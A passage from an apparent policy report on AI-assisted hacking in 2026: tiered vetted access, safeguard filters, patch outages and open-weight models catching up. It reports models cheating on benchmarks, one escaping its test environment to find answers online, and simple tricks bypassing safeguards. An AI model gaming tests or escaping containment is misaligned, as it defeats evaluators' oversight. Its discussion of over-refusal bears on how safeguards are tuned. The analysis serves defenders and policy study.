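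According to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, the project dropped the embargo requirement for most patches in the second quarter of 2026. Only the project's collaborators can now see the test servers, and a contributor can write and test a fix on the day a report arrives. Node.js still repairs flaws before publishing them. More people may see a fix before its release, which makes a leak somewhat more likely, but the fix should be ready sooner and work better.

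The foundation gave the testing delays as its reason, not faster attackers, though AI had added to the pressure. Node.js received 352 reports over the two years before that quarter, or about 15 a month, and 65 of them came in March 2026. The team also cut its release process from 36 steps to 7 and began using a language model to assess reports. Saving time this way helps a small team more than a stricter deadline would, because it leaves more time for repairs.

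### Faulty patches and the November outages

Faster patching has its own risks. PHP's October repair was incomplete even after 71 days of work. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the developers corrected it on November 19, along with other critical flaws. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another PHP flaw had become public two days after the October release. Attackers had therefore known about that flaw for nearly four weeks before the November patches.

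A patch can break the system it is meant to protect. An organization that tests each patch for two weeks catches some of these problems but leaves the security flaw open for two weeks longer. That delay made sense when attackers needed months to build an exploit, but it is harder to justify now that they need less time.

Several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the official explanations.

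| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other office tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions | A software bug that affected its hardware |
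| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and Apple Music, among others | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified communications | Maintenance, according to the agency; PHP patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

United Airlines and Marriott had outages in the same period. Neither the government nor the companies found evidence of a common cause or an attack.

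The NSA outage has the clearest link to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up properly after patching that followed October's PHP warning. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could include installing patches. The network appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

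Some members of Congress blamed the rush to patch for the other outages too. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) relayed a Washington Sun report that the NSA and bank executives had also blamed it in private briefings. One congressional official told the Sun that organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. But Clayton testified that the outages were unrelated, and the public explanations give little support to a common cause. Microsoft's faulty fix dates from the summer, before the PHP patches existed, and the company has not said what it was for.

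Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more outages, but thought the pace was still necessary. Keeping up is hard. PHP's users had urgent patches to install on October 21 and November 19, and on November 17 US authorities urged organizations to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another very common programming language. Calif had also used AI to help find that flaw. A small clinic, unlike a large bank, may be unable to try each patch on a copy of its systems first, and so have to choose between installing it untested and leaving the flaw open.

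## Wider vetted access, and the organizations it does not reach

Anthropic chose roughly 50 organizations for Project Glasswing. A small clinic that has to install its patches untested had no chance of being chosen, and most of the security firms and open-source volunteers whose work protects such a clinic were not included either. AI developers can instead let any defender apply for vetted access at a level that suits their work. OpenAI preferred this approach from the start, and Anthropic had largely adopted it by October 2026.

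The plan dates from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), posted four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best score by an OpenAI model in capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find hidden text, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI promised defenders tiered access to its models' stronger abilities but had not yet decided which abilities to restrict. It also acknowledged that vetting alone would not be enough, because attackers and defenders often use the same knowledge and techniques.

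### The public model came first

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasted OpenAI's decision to open the model to thousands of developers with Anthropic's decision that month to restrict its best model to a select few. By November, OpenAI had released three more versions.

| Vetted version | First users | General model it followed | Time after the general model |
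|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 7 | Approved defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5, late April | About two weeks |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 10 | Individuals and organizations approved for Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 10 to 40 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 5 | A small number of Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Astra, early September | About two months |

In all three cases, the public could use the general model before vetted defenders got the specialized one. Project Glasswing instead gave chosen defenders access first. The advantage of OpenAI's defenders therefore comes from the safeguards on the general model, and lasts only as long as those safeguards work.

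At first, the advantage of vetted access was almost entirely permission. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer security tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), a person familiar with the model put it roughly on a par with Mythos Preview. In May, then, anyone could use GPT-5.5, a model nearly as good as the one Anthropic was withholding, as long as the safeguards didn't block their requests.

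GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in finding zero-days and chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

GPT-6 Cyber was a clearer improvement. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found it better than Astra at most hacking tasks, even when Astra did not refuse them. So an attacker who defeated every safeguard on the public model in November would still have had a weaker tool than OpenAI's chosen customers.

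Astra shows how the staged approach can delay defenders. OpenAI postponed the model in early August because it had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. OpenAI released it about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*) but limited access to its advanced hacking features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). By September 8 the model was reaching ordinary ChatGPT users (WBAP, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out — With A ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Warning*). Yet in November OpenAI was still only widening its early tests of Astra for defensive work (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

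During part of that time, OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use such an exploit to take full control of the machine. Johnson reports that the software's makers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement. The patches help everyone who installs them, including organizations without vetted access to the model.

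### What each level of access allows

OpenAI's May post illustrates the access levels with a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards refuses and offers to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a user approved for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's name at the time for its vetting program, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs the exploit against the live address and takes control of the test server.

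The last step is a crime if the user doesn't have permission to attack that address, and nothing in the request shows whether they do. The earlier step is also risky, because attackers can use an exploit for a published flaw against systems whose owners haven't yet installed the patch. OpenAI concluded that wider access would require more confidence in who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether anyone has authorized the work.

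In August, OpenAI reorganized its program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the automatic filters, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them the specialized models. OpenAI measured how often each combination of model and access level completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

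| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's own refusal training must have been stopping nearly all of them. But the 2.0% probably understates what a dishonest user could get from Daybreak Blue. On ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard 300-turn limit. The model can evidently build advanced exploits at this level of access, and whether it complies seems to depend heavily on how the task is presented.

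Refusals also slow down honest defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI raised the completion rate from 57.3% partly because researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber. In one example, a user asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A company's own testers might need such a tool to see what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it to take over somebody's accounts.

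Vetting users does not prevent the model from attacking systems without permission, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a user sets. In tests without added safety instructions, it avoided attacking off-limits services in 99.93% of cases, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had said in June that it wanted to give many more organizations access to Mythos-class abilities for particular defensive tasks. Companies on its Enterprise plan could get this access through Claude Security, which scanned their code with Mythos 5 and suggested patches. Anthropic made a larger change on October 6, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three and added the Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

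| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
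| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an individual researcher with a paid account could apply to use a Mythos model and might get an answer within two days. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

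Applicants for Red Team Access have to show that attacking systems is their legitimate job. A company's in-house team, for example, needs proof of the company's security program, confirmation that somebody authorizes each test in advance, and either professional certificates or evidence of past work. Each organization also has to promise background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing.

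Much of this protects against theft. A criminal who can't pass the checks can try to steal an account from someone who has passed them, so each new approved user adds another account to target. At least every seven days, Anthropic's customers must replace the keys that let their programs use the model, and from December 15 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1.

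Google runs a similar effort, the Fairwind Program. According to Shao, it has begun offering vetted defenders Google's frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual restrictions on hacking.

### Can a filter separate defence from attack?

Anthropic tested its tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench. The Hacker News reported the results.

| Access to Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
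|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| All safeguards off | 0 | 34 |

Without vetting, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely offer advanced hacking abilities to more defenders.

They do show that Anthropic can give different customers very different amounts of help from the same model. If a criminal obtained Defense Access under a false identity, the filter would still block most of these tasks. That makes it much safer to approve applicants within two days on fairly little evidence.

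But a filter that separates defence from attack must also let defensive work through, and the benchmark tests only whether it blocks attacks. A filter that blocked every request would have scored 50 out of 50 and been useless to defenders. Anthropic has given no figure for how much ordinary defensive work gets through, and it warns approved users that the safeguards may still block some work their tier permits.

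At the Red Team level, the model completed exactly as many of these tasks with the filter on as it did with all safeguards off. Anthropic relies on vetting users at this level, because a hired tester and an attacker make the same requests. OpenAI's jump from 2.0% to 95.0% between Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber reflects the same choice. The technology can enforce a boundary between tiers, but someone still has to decide who gets access to each one.

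The boundary between allowed and blocked uses also matters. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, writes that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it, which would mean that no filter could allow one and block the other. Tests of Mythos Preview suggest that this claim is too strong, since the model improved far more at building exploits than at finding flaws. A tier that allows searching for flaws but blocks exploit building could therefore give defenders a good deal while withholding what attackers lack most.

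Defenders would still lose something because a researcher sometimes has to build the exploit before anyone will write the patch, as happened with PHP. Anthropic limits independent researchers to Defense Access, while OpenAI accepts approved individuals at both levels.

### Matching access to the defender

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a general scheme for such decisions in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It describes three approaches to differential access, for capabilities of increasing risk. Under "Promote Access", the developer encourages wide use. Under "Manage Access", it controls who can use the capability and how. Under "Deny by Default", it refuses nearly everyone. Defenders should have priority even under the strictest approach, so that they can prepare for when attackers get something similar. The developer's choice of approach depends on what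 the model can do, the defender's role, and how mature the defender's security is.

By late 2026, developers were applying all three approaches at once, often to the same underlying model. Anyone could use the public version for everyday secure programming, approved defenders could use a version with fewer safeguards, and only a few organizations could use one with almost none. The obstacles also vary by type of defender. The table below draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules and on the difficulties Project Glasswing ran into.

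| Defender | Most likely way to get access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Large company with its own testers | Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | The wait for a decision, and Anthropic's limit of 75 users |
| Small security-testing firm | Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | Proving that it is legitimate |
| Independent researcher | Defense Access or Daybreak | No exploit-building tier at Anthropic; sharing unpublished work with the developer |
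| Open-source maintainer | Defense Access, or OpenAI's program for selected projects | Time to deal with the findings |
| Clinic without security staff | A security company that uses the model for it | Hiring that company and carrying out its advice |

A small testing firm can satisfy Anthropic with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Without either, it usually needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and a recent document from a client. These are reasonable signs of honesty, but a new firm may have none of them.

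Independent researchers have a different worry, about how developers use their data. In October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that from the end of November it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had switched data sharing off. Researchers make their living by finding flaws that nobody else has found, and many were angry at the thought of training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent misuse. Anthropic also keeps data from nearly everyone in its program to prevent misuse. Monitoring lets a developer catch impostors, so a broad program would be hard to run without it. But it also leaves developers with records of flaws that may not have been fixed yet, and those records would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

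### Organizations that would not use a head start

All of these programs assume that defenders will use a better tool if offered one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) disputes this for what it calls "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. These organizations are unlikely to use a head start even if they are offered one.

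Such neglect may have been a sensible choice. A criminal gains from an attack only if

*chance of success × payment > cost of the attack*

Suppose a gang has a 10% chance of extorting $50,000 from a clinic, which makes the attempt worth $5,000 on average. If an attack takes $20,000 worth of skilled labour, the gang will look for a richer victim. If an AI model cuts the cost to $1,000, the clinic becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed. These figures are invented to illustrate the paper's argument. Attackers will also have exploits ready sooner. The paper therefore concludes that trailing organizations would have to repair their systems faster than today's leading defenders do.

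There is good evidence that many organizations do not use the help they already have. In October, for example, many PHP servers were still running outdated releases, even though the updates were free and no one had to apply for them. An organization that has not installed those updates is unlikely to apply for Defense Access, appoint an administrator and replace its keys every week.

Giving such an organization a model may therefore achieve very little, but others can use one on its behalf. OpenAI expanded a program for security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, on the day it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these partners can build the models into their products and services without giving customers direct access. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which a security firm's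 staff use Claude for a customer and pass on only results they have reviewed.

This makes adoption much easier, but it reaches only organizations that pay a security company, and somebody still has to install the fixes. Some protections don't require the organization to install anything. In May, OpenAI described how network providers could block the requests an attack relies on before all affected machines are patched. If a clinic's website already runs behind such a provider, a new rule there can close its offensive window without anyone at the clinic doing anything. The rule would have to be in place before attackers arrived, and it would not protect equipment outside the provider's network.

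Money is a smaller part of the problem than expertise. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, ten times what Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's partners, but the clinic has no one who would know how to use the credits.

### A small group or a large one

The benefit of wider access depends on whether the added defenders use it. In the earlier example of the hospital and its mail program, suppose a defender needs 99 days from receiving the model to having a patch installed at the hospital. Attackers get an equivalent model on 1 June and need ten days to build an exploit. Under narrow access, a few chosen software makers get the model on 1 April and everyone else waits until 1 June. Under broad access, every vetted maker can have it on 1 April, but with so many users, an attacker steals an approved account on 1 May and uses it unnoticed. The table shows how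 the hospital's offensive window varies with who makes its mail program.

| Maker of the mail program | Narrow access | Broad access with a stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the small group | 28 days | 59 days |
| Not chosen, but would start work on 1 April if allowed | 89 days | 59 days |
| Not chosen, and would not start before 1 June anyway | 89 days | 120 days |

If the maker is capable but was left out of the small group, broad access helps the hospital despite the theft. Even a theft on the first day would only bring the window back to 89 days. If the maker would not have used the access, the hospital bears the additional risk for no benefit.

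Theft of access becomes more likely as a program grows. If each approved organization had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5% among 50 organizations, 18% among 200 and 99% among 5,000. Real organizations are not equally careful. A loss also need not be serious, because the developer can close a stolen account, and if it notices the theft within a few days, the thief may not have produced any exploits. Keeping the group small does not guarantee that outsiders stay out, since some were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

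Saxe argues that restrictions harm defenders more than attackers. He has a point about small security companies. Anthropic does not yet let anyone sell a product in which customers can prompt a model with reduced safeguards, so a startup with a new idea for such a product can't sell it. Criminals who still succeed by exploiting old flaws lose little without the newest model. His argument is weaker for building exploits, where attackers had no equally good substitute in the spring.

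Others have argued for broad access on policy grounds. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published an argument for promoting defenders' access. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has raised the concern that large firms benefit most from selective programs. Project Glasswing partly supports this concern, because Microsoft and Google accounted for most of the partners' published flaws in Mosk's study. But small clinics also run Microsoft and Google software, and they benefit from the repairs without having access themselves. The concern applies more strongly to software that no large firm maintains.

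O'Shei thinks vetting for GPT-6 Cyber gives large vendors a welcome head start but leaves independent open-source maintainers to deal with whatever others find in their code. He overstates how far vetting shuts maintainers out, since they can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals and OpenAI gives selected projects a scanning tool and free usage. But an account doesn't give maintainers more time, and broader access lets more people send them vulnerability reports.

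The developers are responding by widening access as their controls improve. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, from dishonest users and from the models themselves, but considers broad access essential because attackers will soon have similar tools. Anthropic waited longer because it did not think the safeguards were ready. Both companies also have a commercial motive. Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to companies, and the research firm Gartner expects the AI security market to nearly double this year to $51.3 billion. The prospect of sales gives both developers a reason to approve paying customers quickly, but much less reason to look for organizations that never apply.

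## How soon rival and open-weight models caught up

OpenAI's case for giving many defenders access depends on a forecast that attackers will soon have similar tools. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a rival closed model, whose developer also keeps its parameters private, came close to matching it. The first open-weight model with similar skill at building exploits appeared in August 2026, four to five months after the announcement.

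### GPT-5.5, two weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. AISI reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack on the simulated network "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had earlier completed it in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

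In later tests, AISI recorded 3 successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two, because equally good models with nine successes between them would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI also pointed out that a developer can improve a model considerably without releasing a new one, so a rival may match the version that outsiders have tested and still trail the developer's current version.

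AISI's shorter tests gave similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 each passed about half.

Rivals took longer to catch up at building exploits. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. By August 10, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber was solving 32.1% of ExploitGym, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview in the benchmark's original test. If the test conditions were similar, OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview in about four months, though with a model available only to vetted customers.

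Defenders can keep a head start over attackers even after a rival releases a closed model. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and OpenAI could close an attacker's account. But any company could use GPT-5.5 to search its own code, so Project Glasswing's members had less of an advantage over other defenders.

### Open-weight models, months later

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't cut off their access. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

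The two ends of the July range come from different tests of the same model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking an encryption scheme. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

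Both of those closed models came before the capability jump. Opus 4.6 built few working exploits, so an open-weight equivalent did not give attackers the capability Anthropic was withholding. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, between 116 and 146 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete exploits unaided, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its April warning was right. But the US government's Center for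 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes using GLM-5.3 to attack six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, but one was free to download within three months. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the recommended head start for two flaws is 168 days. That would have run from April 7 to September 22, so the release of GLM-5.3 would have cut it short.

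### Why the estimates differ

Later figures seem to disagree about whether the gap is still shrinking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind, based on when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

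| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap counted up to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of early to mid-2025 | Hacking | Their release | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Its release in June 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Its release in June 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
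| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Release of its weights on November 4 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | December 3 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | December 3 | 177 days |

Much of the difference is between measures of hacking and measures of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a four-month gap in general ability in May, well below its October figure for hacking. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in July. But according to Aspen Digital, AISI and CAISI found it well below the newest closed models at hacking, though above GLM-5.2. A defender who planned around Raschka's figure would probably expect attackers too early.

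The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement, since it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces the current one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap grew from 64 days to 93 although the model itself had not changed. The gap on the day the weights come out is more useful to defenders, because attackers can start using the model then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as matching the best closed models of six to seven months "ago". If they were counting back from October, the gap at its August release was closer to four or five months, which fits AISI's range.

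The measured lag also depends on which models are compared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was nearly twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and defenders with early access would have had a longer lead than his figures show.

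AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models can do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. A separate Lyptus Research study, which The Decoder covered, used 291 tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind.

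Scores can also mislead because models cheat. The security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to get some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If open-weight models cheat more often than closed ones, or testers catch them less often, the gap between the two is larger than it looks.

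### Why a gap in scores is not a countdown to attacks

Someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for Kimi K3. A criminal gang could rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model, but either would take money and some skill. The gang would still have to choose a target, break in and stay hidden.

Attackers may also have no reason to change their methods. In September, after GLM-5.3's release, Sanabria cited some evidence that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, but he had not seen much to suggest that using it to create zero-days was becoming the norm.

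Some attackers won't wait for an open-weight release. They can steal an approved account, trick a closed model into helping, or break into the developer's systems. The open-weight gap measures roughly how long it takes for a capable model to become available to everyone, and the best-equipped attackers may have had one for months by then.

Opinion shifted during the year. In June, Lawfare agreed with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that nobody could restrict AI's offensive abilities to trusted users any longer. That was fair for finding flaws but about two months early for building exploits, because GLM-5.3 did not exist yet. By October 30, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the sceptical view that his newsletter, Interconnects, had taken in the spring. A run of critical flaws,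 including those in PHP, had persuaded him that the risks were starting to materialize. Those flaws are better evidence of risk from AI in general than from open-weight models, since the researchers who scanned PHP used Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing training data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Before publishing the weights, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend the hacking ability of freely available models, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

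Moonshot measured the effect by training one version with the material and one without, then testing both in-house on exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called this part of the announcement unusually frank but noted that outsiders could not check the numbers before the weights came out.

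The cut doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but removed only a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training by trial and error across hundreds of kinds of task, including long programming projects. That training may explain the remaining hacking ability. Anthropic also attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to programming and long tasks. Training a model to be excellent at programming probably also gives it most of the ability it needs to build exploits.

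The cut can be converted very roughly into time. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3. If the full 57-point gain had come at a steady pace, the 9.5-point cut would equal about 16 days of progress. But the last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain. On a log-odds scale, where a rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large as one from 50% to 60%, the cut equals about 27 days. It may therefore have given defenders two to four more weeks, if attackers had nothing better.

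Attackers probably had a better option in DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. Removing training data would slow the spread of hacking ability much more if every leading open-weight developer did it. Anyone with enough computing power could also train the missing material back in, though this takes more work than removing a model's refusals.

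Still, the measure seems to have done little harm to the model's general performance. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test and led Raschka's ranking of open-weight models. Moonshot gave no general scores for a version without it, so the exact loss is unknown. A few weeks' delay is worth having for so small an apparent loss, but most organizations need much longer than that to install a patch.

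### Cheaper models that are good enough

An attacker does not need the best model if a cheaper one can do the job. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in testing, on models such as GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Six months earlier, models of this class had got lost in moderately complex tasks, but now they could mostly finish them and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with more time they could sometimes overtake the frontier models.

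AISI's prices show how large the difference can be. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

A hypothetical model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. Repeated attempts work best when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, where failures have no consequences. Against a live network, 71 attempts would probably set off an alarm. Repetition also doesn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even then.

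XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them, almost the reverse of the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. XBOW puts more weight on live websites, while those benchmarks use browsers, operating systems and other programs, so a model can lead in one kind of exploit and not in another. GPT-5.5 did particularly well in XBOW's tests. It missed 10% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for GPT-5, and did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. Attackers who target websites may therefore have had little reason to wait for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview.

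### Whom withholding delays

Withholding an AI model affects attackers differently if some can get a substitute quickly and others cannot. Commey builds a model of social welfare around this difference, with three groups besides the developer. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, seek a substitute through theft, intermediaries or a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries attack only when a tool is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organizations and software projects, and often lack the sophisticated adversaries' ways of getting a substitute.

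The developer can choose among four policies. The last column shows roughly when each gives the best outcome with Commey's other starting values.

| Policy | What the developer does | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the model on its own servers or restricts who can use it | Opportunists would do severe harm, and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find a substitute |
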